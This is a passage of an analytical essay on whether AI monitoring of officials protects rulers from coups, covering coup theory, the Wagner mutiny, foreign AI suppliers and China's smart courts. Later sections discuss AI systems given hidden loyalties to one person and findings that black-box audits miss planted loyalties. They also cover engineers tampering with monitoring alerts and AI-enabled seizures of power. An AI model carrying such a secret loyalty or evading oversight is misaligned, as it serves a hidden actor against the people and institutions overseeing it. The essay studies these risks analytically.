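With better detection, a plot of thirty people will almost certainly be discovered, while a plot of three still has an even chance of staying secret. The risk of discovery also grows with preparation time. If each plotter has a 2% chance of being detected in any month, ten plotters who need six months to prepare have only a 30% chance of keeping their secret.

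The independence assumption can overstate how many plots monitoring exposes, because precautions such as meeting in person and leaving phones at home make all the plotters harder to detect at once. Suppose half of all ten-person plots are so careful that software never detects any member, while each member of the other plots faces a 40% chance of detection. The average chance per person is still 20%, but about 50% of the plots stay secret instead of 11%. The assumption can also understate the number exposed, because two colonels whose records look ordinary separately may look suspicious once software links their repeated visits to the same town on the same days.

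Assuming that one detection exposes the plot also favors the ruler. An alert is only a lead, and in the earlier example of 2,000 commanders, about half of the alerts concerned loyal officers. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that having people verify alerts creates a bottleneck, which removes much of the speed that made AI attractive. Investigators may have a plotter's name on their list but reach it too late to stop the coup.

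### Monitoring in place of older coup-proofing

Many older coup-proofing methods make an army worse at fighting. Rival forces that distrust each other coordinate badly in war. Commanders who change posts every year have little time to get to know their troops, and a ruler who gives key commands to relatives passes over better officers.

Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in Foreign Affairs (2026) that AI could offer rulers a way out. Part of their argument, according to Gunitsky's summary, is that rulers could keep better track of their subordinates, which might deter shirking and foot-dragging. He calls this "agency alignment via monitoring". If this worked well enough, a ruler could appoint the best general available, leave that general in post for years and put the whole army under one command.

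Monitoring that prevents coups would ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Suppose a ruler falls after either a lost war or a coup. An able general has an 80% chance of winning the war but brings a 30% risk of a coup, while a crony has a 60% chance of winning and brings a 2% risk. The ruler survives both dangers 56% of the time with the able general and 59% with the crony, so the crony gets the job. If monitoring stops half of all coups, the ruler's chance of survival rises to 68% with the able general but stays at about 59% with the crony, making the able general the safer choice.

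Monitoring would help less with McMahon and Slantchev's version of the guardianship dilemma, because a general's messages may not reveal how strong the outside enemy is. A ruler with that problem might gain more from software that analyses satellite images of the enemy's army.

Rulers may also keep their older defences when they add software. Gunitsky notes that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts, and that Gulf monarchies still rely on foreign guards. The United Arab Emirates, whose capital is Abu Dhabi, now has one of the world's most ambitious plans for AI in government. There seems to be no documented case of a ruler disbanding a guard force because software had made it unnecessary.

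### How coups start and why they succeed

Coup attempts are rare, and about half succeed. *Coups and Regimes*, a dissertation that draws on data collected by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, counts 491 attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4%. The success rate varies widely between countries. Nine of thirteen attempts succeeded in Haiti, and none of thirteen did in Venezuela.

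Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the overall success rate of coups reflects how much risk plotters will accept rather than how well rulers defend themselves. On this view, better monitoring could prevent many attempts without changing the share of the remaining ones that succeed. Capozza's model also implies that extra participants help a plot only if they bring arms, command of troops or access to the ruler. Plots can therefore stay small, which limits a monitoring system that works best against large groups.

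Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats a coup, once it has begun, as a coordination game in which each soldier wants to be on the winning side and the side that most soldiers join wins. Soldiers find it hard to judge whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing wrongly is extremely dangerous (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*). Plotters therefore try to persuade everyone that the outcome is already settled. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces the argument to work on common knowledge, meaning facts that everybody knows and knows that others know. An announcement on national radio can create common knowledge.

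Singh combined statistics on coup attempts with interviews that he and his associates conducted with participants and bystanders in Ghana. Coups from the top of the military succeed much more often than coups from the middle and lower ranks. This fits the theory, since senior officers can call a meeting and make a coup look like the army's decision. The review in Australian Outlook objects that senior officers may just control more force. Both explanations could be partly true, and under either one, a ruler most needs to watch senior officers.

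If Singh is right, many of the soldiers who decide a coup never took part in the plot. They were in barracks when it began and followed whoever seemed to be winning, so searching their earlier messages would not have exposed them. Monitoring beforehand can find only the core plotters. But during the coup itself, a ruler gains a great deal from knowing which units are moving and quickly telling the others that the attempt is failing. Erdoğan got that message out in 2016 without AI, by appearing on television through a video call on a phone.

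A ruler can also guard against coups by counterbalancing, which means setting other armed forces against the regular military. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin 2018) tested this practice using data on state security forces across countries and sixteen case studies. It found that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers an incentive to resist and less because it made a coup harder to coordinate.

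This finding weakens the case for replacing a presidential guard with software. The guard is valuable largely because it is willing to fight, and a warning system cannot defend a palace. Monitoring might prevent some coup attempts, which counterbalancing the army with rival forces apparently does not. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that rival forces do not deter soldiers from trying to seize power and can provoke new attempts. They also make an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, according to her summary in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). A ruler who wants fewer attempts and fewer successes would have reason to use both the guard and the software, but would still face the military weakness that rival forces bring.

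Some risk factors for coups have little to do with secret plotting. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which presents a student project, identifies military influence in government as the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. Where generals already have that much influence, they may well run the monitoring system or decide who gets its reports.

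No study yet measures the effect of AI monitoring on coups. Tokson's evidence concerns protests. A good study would be hard to do, partly because coup attempts are rare. If 30 governments each used such monitoring for five years, they would face about six attempts at the historical rate. Even if monitoring did nothing, they would face three or fewer about 15% of the time, so a drop by half would be weak evidence that it works. Governments that fear a coup are also more likely to buy the software, and they may never disclose the plots it stops.

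### Striking first

Monitoring can make a coup more attractive if officers think they are about to be purged anyway. Suppose ruling is worth 1 to a general, prison or death is worth 0 and a secure career is worth 0.6. A coup would succeed 45% of the time, so a general who feels safe stays loyal. If the general instead sees a chance q of being purged whatever happens, loyalty is worth only

(1 − q) × 0.6

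and a coup becomes the better bet once q passes 25%. False alarms push q up, because a loyal general has no way to be sure of passing the test. But monitoring also makes coups harder. If it cuts the chance of success to 20%, q has to pass 67% before the general rebels. The dangerous system for a ruler is one that frightens generals more than it hinders them.

In Capozza's model, fence-sitters also have reason to act early, because the winners purge the losers. De Bruin's book offers some evidence that officers react similarly to rival forces: creating a new one raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The review adds that De Bruin could not rule out the possibility that rulers create such forces because they already face a higher risk. If new monitoring provokes officers in the same way, the most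 dangerous time would be after the ruler announces it and before it works.

Turkey's coup attempt in 2016 shows that exposure can hasten a coup and still help the ruler. Turkish prosecutors said the plotters had planned to begin at three in the morning, but moved the start to the previous evening after an officer alerted the intelligence service. Soldiers then tried to close the Bosphorus bridges while the streets were full of people. The rushed coup was probably easier to defeat than the one the plotters had planned.

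### The Wagner mutiny

Wagner was a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. For months Prigozhin attacked the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, in public videos. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 23 June Prigozhin announced a march against the military leadership. By the next morning his men held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving towards Moscow. The column shot down several military aircraft before he called off the march that evening, under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

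The Russian state seems to have had some warning of Prigozhin's mutiny. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that he had planned to seize Shoigu and Gerasimov, that Russia's domestic security service learned of this two days ahead, and that he moved early because of the leak. Viktor Zolotov, the head of Russia's National Guard, also said the authorities had known a mutiny was coming, though he had an obvious interest in looking well informed. Even without secret intelligence, the Kremlin knew that Prigozhin was armed, had a public grievance, and faced a deadline he had refused to accept.

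Better detection would therefore have added little. President Vladimir Putin's government either did not believe Prigozhin would act or did not respond to the warning in time. Once the column was moving, anyone could follow it on social media, yet it met little resistance on the ground. Many soldiers may have been waiting to see who would win, as Singh's theory predicts. They didn't join Prigozhin in large numbers either, which may be one reason he stopped.

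The mutiny fits what Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, calls the gap between seeing and enforcing. AI can improve a ruler's surveillance, but the ruler still depends on people to use force, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. An AI system might have tracked Wagner's fuel purchases and predicted its exact route, but someone would still have had to order a brigade to block the road, and the brigade would have had to obey.

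Anastasopoulos and Lian write that AI-driven street cameras in Iran did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime had enough men who were willing to shoot, and it survived by using extreme violence. The death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

Wagner's march is an imperfect test of whether monitoring prevents coups. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin, and he had a private army with tanks, which few plotters have. Gunitsky argues that Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening, and that a future ruler may depend on engineers who could delay the monitoring system's alerts.

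### Fewer plotters, closer to the ruler

Suppose a ruler faces one ten-person plot among ordinary officers and one three-person plot among close associates. When the chance of detecting each plotter rises from 2% to 20%, the expected number of plots that stay secret falls by 65%, from 1.76 to 0.62. The three-person plot's share of that number rises from 54% to 83%.

The shift is larger if monitoring works badly on insiders, as it probably does. A defence minister and a security chief who talk every day are doing their jobs, so their call records won't look unusual. If detection stays at 2% for the three insiders, the ruler is still safer overall, but the number of surviving plots falls by only 40%. The insiders, who have the best chance of success, account for nine-tenths of the plots that survive.

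The officials plotting a coup may also control the monitoring. The KGB, the largest surveillance organisation in the world, did not protect the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, from the coup of August 1991, because its chairman was one of the leaders of the plot, along with the defence minister. The American ambassador had warned Gorbachev of a plot two months earlier, but he dismissed the warning. The coup collapsed after three days, when the plotters failed to convince enough of the army that they had won.

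Some coups hardly need a conspiracy. Koehler and Albrecht, in *Revolutions and the Military*, describe "endgame coups", in which military leaders step in during a mass uprising to preserve the authoritarian system. The generals may decide this within days, after years of real loyalty, so their earlier messages would give no warning. Surveillance could still protect the ruler indirectly by keeping protests too small for the generals to face that decision. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could also let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. A lone plotter has nobody to recruit, and so avoids the contacts that monitoring is best at finding.

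Timoneda argues that failed coups often lead dictators to gather more power in their own hands. Monitoring that causes coups to fail when they would otherwise have succeeded could therefore make a ruler's control more personal, even if the number of attempts stays the same.

Dictatorships have become more durable. The typical one ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since, according to figures by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright in Democracy Digest. They link this to digital tools, mainly as a defence against mass protest, which they consider the greatest threat to such regimes today. The figures are weak evidence about the effects of AI monitoring of officials, because it hardly existed in the first half of the period since 2000. If such monitoring prevents broad military plots, individual rulers will most likely stay longer, often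 until they die or close associates remove them.

That makes succession more important, and monitoring could affect it in opposite ways. An heir has much to gain from the ruler's death, so rulers often avoid naming one. A ruler who can watch the heir closely may feel safe enough to choose one early and let that person build a following, which would make the handover smoother. A more suspicious ruler might use the same system to remove anyone capable of taking over. In either case, whoever controls the files when the ruler dies has an advantage, which gives every rival a reason to act quickly. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took charge of the Soviet security police. A few of his colleagues planned his arrest in private conversations, and that June army officers carried it out at a meeting in the Kremlin.

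## Who controls the people and machines that do the watching?

A ruler who replaces informants with software still depends on the engineers who build it, connect it to the records and keep it running. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected the emperor and eventually sold the throne. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, most of whom could see only a small part of its files. A monitoring system might need a few dozen engineers, some of whom could alter its findings.

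### What engineers can do to an alert

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that engineers can decide which threats the software flags and what reaches the ruler, "without anyone in the palace noticing". Dana Kovic, the land official in the earlier example, had a risk score of 90, above the threshold of 70. If an engineer cut the weight of a family tie from 25 points to 4, Kovic's score would fall to 69 and no investigator would open the file. An engineer could also create a false alert about a rival by adding somebody else's flat to the rival's record. This would look like an honest mistake, because matching errors already put the wrong assets in thousands of files.

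Gunitsky thinks the engineers' work is too technical for a ruler to evaluate. This is mostly right, but a ruler could, for example, have an outsider plant invented suspicious records without telling the engineers, then check whether the alerts arrive. If the engineers were hiding half of all alerts, ten such tests would almost certainly expose them. But engineers protecting a single general would pass every test that involved anyone else. Planted records can therefore expose negligence, but they are a poor way to catch a conspiracy, which is what the ruler fears most.

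Engineers have no troops, so they are dangerous mainly as accomplices. In the earlier example, a plot of ten people had an 11% chance of staying secret when the security service had a 20% chance of detecting each member. If the plotters recruit an engineer who cuts the chance of detecting each member to 2%, the plot of eleven has an 80% chance of staying secret.

Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that rulers already feel their dependence on technical workers. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, IT workers got full waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to hold on to all its engineers because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need or train replacements quickly.

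The favours show that the Russian state needed programmers. They are weaker evidence that it feared the programmers who run surveillance, because banks, telephone networks and arms factories needed them too, and any government losing skilled workers in a war might have done the same.

The people in charge of a government's data may themselves be corrupt. Guizhou is the Chinese province whose software caught a party secretary using a government car. Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025) reports that Jing Yaping, who had run the province's Big Data Development Administration until retiring the previous October, came under investigation in February 2025. She was the second former head of the agency to be investigated in less than seven months, after her predecessor, Ma Ningyu. The one-line announcement about Jing alleged "serious violations of discipline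 and law", so there is no basis for saying that she tampered with any monitoring. Her case does show that inspectors could still investigate people who had run the data agency.

### Suppliers abroad

Local governments in Hunan could switch off Zero Trust because they ran it, but a foreign supplier can switch off a system that its user wants to keep. Gunitsky notes that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it, and that even in China private companies build the leading models. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the giant Abu Dhabi data centre that is the United Arab Emirates' flagship AI project. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) says that in Africa the computing power, the contracts and the technical talent sit with "the state and its foreign suppliers". Its point is that citizens have none of these. A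 ruler who shares them with a supplier does not fully control them either.

Access to an AI model can end abruptly, as it did in June 2026 on the orders of the United States government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on 12 June the company was ordered to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, had to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

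The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and thought the problem was minor. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government has not published the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, and the government had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law allows this.

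The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to DW, it did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

There is no report of a government losing a monitoring system during those 18 days. A government that relied on Fable 5 could have switched to another Anthropic model, since the others stayed available, but it would have had to set its thresholds again. The timing of an outage matters more than its length, because a ruler who lost the system in the week of a coup could not wait weeks for it to return. This could happen even if the United States were not acting against that ruler.

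A supplier may also see what its customers are doing. According to its statement, Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. A government that used the model to read its officials' email might therefore leave a month of that email with a foreign company, subject to foreign law.

One answer is to insist on domestic models. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that on 2 December a Kremlin official, Boris Rapoport, urged the state to quickly build its own ideology into AI. He estimated that most Russian AI users depend on foreign models. The Russian government is restricting access to those models and promoting Russian ones. Relying on domestic models would protect the Kremlin from an American order but leave it more dependent on its own engineers.

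### What suppliers forbid

AI companies also publish rules for their customers. Anthropic's usage policy, revised in September 2025, bars customers from tracking people's location, emotional state or communications without their consent, and from scoring their trustworthiness without notice or consent. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work. The Hefei institute's loyalty test would probably violate both policies.

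The rules are less clear about ordinary monitoring of officials. A government is an employer, and can make consent to searches of work email a condition of the job. Searching that email for evidence of bribes may be legitimate, but the government could search the same email for critics of the president. The AI supplier would have to work out the purpose of a search from the requests it receives.

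A powerful customer can also retaliate. In February 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the directive, issued in June, was part of the same dispute. The government has not confirmed this, and it later lifted the directive. Still, other suppliers will have noticed that a company can be penalized for refusing.

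Open-weight models weaken this check much further, because the developer has no account to close. Some can run without a data centre. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted about running one from Alibaba's Qwen family on a laptop (Willison (2026)). By the earlier estimate, a government could easily afford to have an open-weight model read everything its officials write.

Closed models can be copied too. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that America's adversaries can reproduce the abilities of publicly released models by harvesting their outputs, without breaking into anything. A supplier can therefore deny a ruler the best model and its technical support, but the second-best model is probably good enough for reading office email.

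### Can a ruler replace the officials?

Gunitsky thinks AI offers rulers the more ambitious option of doing without untrustworthy subordinates altogether, instead of monitoring them. At a forum in Moscow in 2025, the Russian minister for digital development said that AI could do the jobs of half the state's officials, or "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

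In practice, governments have taken more modest steps. The clearest case of AI replacing people comes from Russian state television. In March 2022 an editor, Marina Ovsyannikova, interrupted the evening news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, has since said that some of its anchors are AI-generated, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Such anchors also won't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did.

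Other reported uses help officials with their work. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia's Investigative Committee says its software searches video footage for suspects, but investigators still run the cases. The US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last list under President Biden, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders note in *Essays* (2026). The list counts only uses, so it does not show how many officials lost their jobs or how many planned uses went ahead.

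The Emirati target is also a share of operations. Agents might handle half of all operations by renewing every driving licence and trade permit, without replacing a single army officer, judge or police commander. Those few posts matter far more for entrenchment than the total number of operations that agents handle, because the people who hold them can refuse to carry out an abuse of power.

### Loyal to one leader, or secretly to someone else

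Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did take over those posts. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, so power is spread among many people who have to be won over. AI systems could instead be "singularly loyal", obeying one person or a small group. A leader with enough of them could stage a coup, or rule after one, without needing human supporters.

They don't think this requires a leader who plans a coup from the start. One of their scenarios begins with a popular president who deploys AI across the executive branch and wants it to prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on their legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. A war or other emergency could also hurry a government into deploying such systems. Even careful designers would face hard choices, such as what an AI system should do when a president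 and a court disagree about the law.

A developer could also give a system a hidden loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues that defines this as an undisclosed orientation, deliberately built in, to advance a particular actor's interests. Davidson and colleagues think executives at leading AI companies are the most likely source, but it could also be foreign states or government officials. They worry most about a time when AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because a loyalty hidden in one generation could pass to the next with few humans watching. A monitoring system with a hidden loyalty would be an extreme form of digital praetorian, because the same model might serve every ministry and all its copies would protect the same person.

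The argument rests on scenarios, and no government is known to have suffered either kind of coup. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that both kinds of loyalty would become a serious danger only once AI much more capable than the models of that time was deployed throughout the government or the armed forces. Models have improved a great deal since, but no government has deployed them on that scale. A ruler would also need to be confident that the training had worked, but methods for controlling what models do are still imperfect. Kwon and colleagues call hidden loyalties "a Serious but Addressable Threat" in the title of their paper.

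Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty in an AI model depends heavily on what they can access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that, in small open-weight models, audits from outside mostly missed a planted loyalty to a politician, while checks of the training data caught it. A government that rents a model or downloads its weights rarely gets the training data, so it usually cannot run that check. Building a model domestically would solve this only if nobody involved had tampered with it. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders with direct access to training systems among the main threats, alongside foreign states that might recruit them.

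### Does it help to add more watchers?

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no one group controls them all. They want to protect democracies from coups, but a dictator could use the same method to stay in power. Rulers have used rival security agencies in a similar way to guard against coups.

Suppose each monitoring team has a 10% chance of secretly working for a plotter, independently of the others. The ruler can employ one team, or give three teams the same records and compare their alerts.

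| What the ruler acts on | Chance that a plotter can hide a real alert | Chance that a plotter can plant a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One team's alert | 10% | 10% |
| An alert from any of three teams | 0.1% | 27% |
| An alert that all three teams raise | 27% | 0.1% |
| An alert that at least two of three teams raise | 2.8% | 2.8% |

When three rival teams monitor officials, acting on any one team's alert makes a plot much harder to hide, but lets a single corrupt team frame an innocent general. Requiring all three to agree makes framing harder, but lets one corrupt team conceal a plot. A majority rule reduces both risks, so rival teams can make a ruler less dependent on any one group. However, all three teams can then read every official's file, and any of them can leak it.

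The improvement also depends on the teams being independent. If all three use the same model and there is a 3% chance that its developer has tampered with it, the risk under the majority rule roughly doubles, to 5.7%. The teams may share a source of data too, so three honest teams will all miss a meeting if the border police have deleted the travel record.

A second AI model could do some of the checking for a ruler who cannot read code. It could review every change to the monitoring software and report any that removed a name or lowered a weight. Two models from one developer might share a hidden loyalty, so the ruler could pair an American model with a Chinese one, since their developers are unlikely to collude. But if the developers hosted the models, both countries might be able to see which of the ruler's generals were under suspicion.

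Someone also has to compare the results and decide whom to investigate. In the earlier example of 2,000 commanders, the software flagged about 38 people, and a ruler could personally read three lists of that length. With two million officials, each list would have more than 20,000 names, and the ruler would have to trust someone else to read them.

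## What checks on power are lost when officials are watched?

Many of the officials a ruler might want to find would refuse, delay or expose something the ruler wants done, but have no wish to seize power. Maria Nagawa, a researcher at Stanford University, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa argues that the laws protecting them need updating because illiberal leaders can now use AI to see much of what officials could once hide.

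Monitoring affects officials who resist orders secretly more than those who refuse them openly. Leaving a file in a drawer works only if nobody looks, whereas a minister already knows about a refusal made in person.

### Refusing and stalling

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The head of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not complied. Yoon denies giving the order. Within hours, lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

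Monitoring matters most before an order is given, when the ruler decides who will receive it. It adds little once a commander has refused outright, because the refusal is already plain. Suppose an unlawful arrest needs the cooperation of five officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all five cooperate is 33%. If the ruler uses monitoring to replace the likeliest refusers, and so lowers each official's chance of refusing to 5%, that chance rises to 77%. The software can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, because passing over a loyal officer harms a ruler much less than dismissing one.

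Monitoring is a greater threat to officials who stall. In June 2017, President Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have the special counsel Robert Mueller removed. According to Mueller's report, McGahn did not act on the instruction and the president did not follow up. An AI agent tracking the president's instructions would have reported within days that nothing had happened. Location data would similarly show that a column of troops had taken three hours to cross a city. But software can detect a delay more easily than its cause, and officials can usually give a reason for the delay.

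### Dissent and leaks

Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to object to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel, whose rules forbid reprisals. In January 2017, about 1,000 of them signed a memo opposing a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". Monitoring could reveal what the signatures don't, such as who wrote the first draft and who nearly signed, and a later minister could search decades of objections in seconds. Fewer people would then start such a memo, and the government would hear fewer honest warnings.

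Leaks are easier still to trace. In 2017 someone sent a news site a classified report on Russian hacking. The FBI said in a court filing that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer. She went to prison. That search needed no AI, but software could now run the same check on every sensitive document before anything appears in the press. Governments are entitled to protect some secrets, but this search would work just as well against an official who gave a newspaper proof of a minister's bribes.

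Whistleblowing through official channels depends less on secrecy than on who receives the complaint. In 2019 an intelligence official reported to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson found the complaint credible and alerted Congress. Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

### Keeping a low profile in Slovakia

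Officials often resist quietly. *How expert bureaucrats survive under illiberal governments* (Policy & Politics Journal Blog, 2026) reports Katarina Staronova and Michal Sedlačko's interviews with expert civil servants in the analytical units of Slovak ministries, who had worked through the arrival of a populist radical right government in 2023. Before the government took office, the analysts had considered what would make them resign, such as orders to manipulate data or get around the law. But as a group they rejected open confrontation and tried to keep people from leaving. They presented themselves to the new ministers as an "in-house consultancy", avoided sensitive subjects and tried to limit the damage from badly designed policies.

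In the usual result, which Staronova and Sedlačko call "weak survival", the units kept their expertise and institutional memory but lost autonomy and influence. Units whose work clashed most with the government's ideology were more likely to be dismantled anyway. The study covers one group of experts in one country and does not involve AI monitoring, but it suggests that officials may give up much of their influence even without surveillance software. Monitoring could still make matters worse, because the analysts coordinated through professional networks, which message records would reveal.

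### How China's courts warn their judges

Judges can overrule other officials, so their independence matters more than that of most officials. China has gone furthest in monitoring judges. In its "smart courts", they work on digital platforms that record each step of a case. The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI had a role in every verdict, according to Stephen Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*.

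The platforms respond to a real problem. Court presidents and division heads used to approve the rulings of the judges below them, a practice that *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) links to widespread corruption. Reforms that began in 2014 took away this power, made judges responsible for their rulings for life and required a record of every intervention. Court leaders then became afraid to supervise at all, in case it counted as interference, and worried that they were losing control of sensitive cases.

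A national system called Faxin 2.0 shows judges similar cases and the usual range of outcomes. If a judge wants to award an injured worker 300,000 yuan when awards in similar cases run from 80,000 to 150,000, the system warns the judge, logs the warning under the judge's account and queues the case for review by a superior, according to *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026). The worker sees the judgment and the judge's ordinary reasons, but not the warning or the range. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork, reports that judges must justify such departures to the court's leaders before going ahead. Departing from the consensus may seriously harm a judge's career, according to *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023).

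Other software flags politically sensitive cases. The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, built a platform that does this using lists of criteria and a decision tree. The flagged cases include disputes that could affect social stability and some cases in which a government department is a party. The platform alerts a court leader, and sufficiently sensitive cases also go to the court one level up. The leader must pick a response from a menu, and the platform records any failure to respond. Under the court's rules, the leader may read the file, attend the hearing or replace the judge, but must refer any disagreement over the ruling to a meeting of judges or a committee.

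The best argument for these platforms is that they also monitor court leaders. Papagianneas cites research that found leaders avoided registering their interventions and could use their power over careers to dissuade judges from registering them. Automatic recording makes such interventions harder to hide. But a platform cannot record what a court president says to a judge over dinner, and the 2021 national guidance did not explicitly ban oral instructions.

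Warnings about unusual rulings can expose bribery too. If similar offenders get four to six years, a judge who sells a one-year sentence will have to explain it. But a judge could sell a four-year sentence to someone who deserved six without triggering a warning. The system also flags departures from past rulings whatever the motive, so if past judges sided with the county government in land disputes, an honest judge who rules for a villager could get the same warning as a judge who took money. The past rulings are themselves a skewed standard because, as Lim and Akdemir note, the authorities screen politically sensitive material out of the court databases.

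There is little evidence on results. Papagianneas relies mainly on the courts' own reports, which describe how the platforms are supposed to work. In one report, courts in Jiangxi province admit that some local courts made little use of the province's platform. Papagianneas and Junius write that there is no empirical proof that Faxin makes rulings more consistent, and Lim and Akdemir suspect that some judges appear to comply with the system while deciding as they like. The public does seem to have benefited. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* describes a study based on a survey of about 1,000 internet users and interviews with over 100 people seeking legal aid. The study found that court technology was helping with backlogs and offering cheaper ways to settle disputes.

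Chinese judges were already not independent of the party, so they had less independence to lose than judges elsewhere. Luo argues that they are now also losing the freedom to reason for themselves in routine cases. Judges in one Jiangsu court used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a platform that drafts whole opinions. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* that in other countries, enthusiasm for algorithms in government could combine with attacks on judicial authority.

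### Who oversees the monitors?

If an American agency searched its staff's messages for criticism of the president, as Reuters' sources said one planned to, its inspector general would be an obvious person to look into it. Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and wrongdoing inside federal agencies and work independently of the agencies' leaders. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 of them. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that they got identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies that have an inspector general. There is no evidence that Trump dismissed them to protect a monitoring programme. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025).

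The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken this law, writing "That much is obvious", as CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate them because she did not consider 30 days of lost work an irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

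Federal workers who think they lost their jobs unlawfully can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. By law, the president could remove its members only for cause. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled this restriction invalid and upheld Trump's dismissal of one member, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). Under that ruling, a president can dismiss without cause the board members who decide whether other dismissals were lawful.

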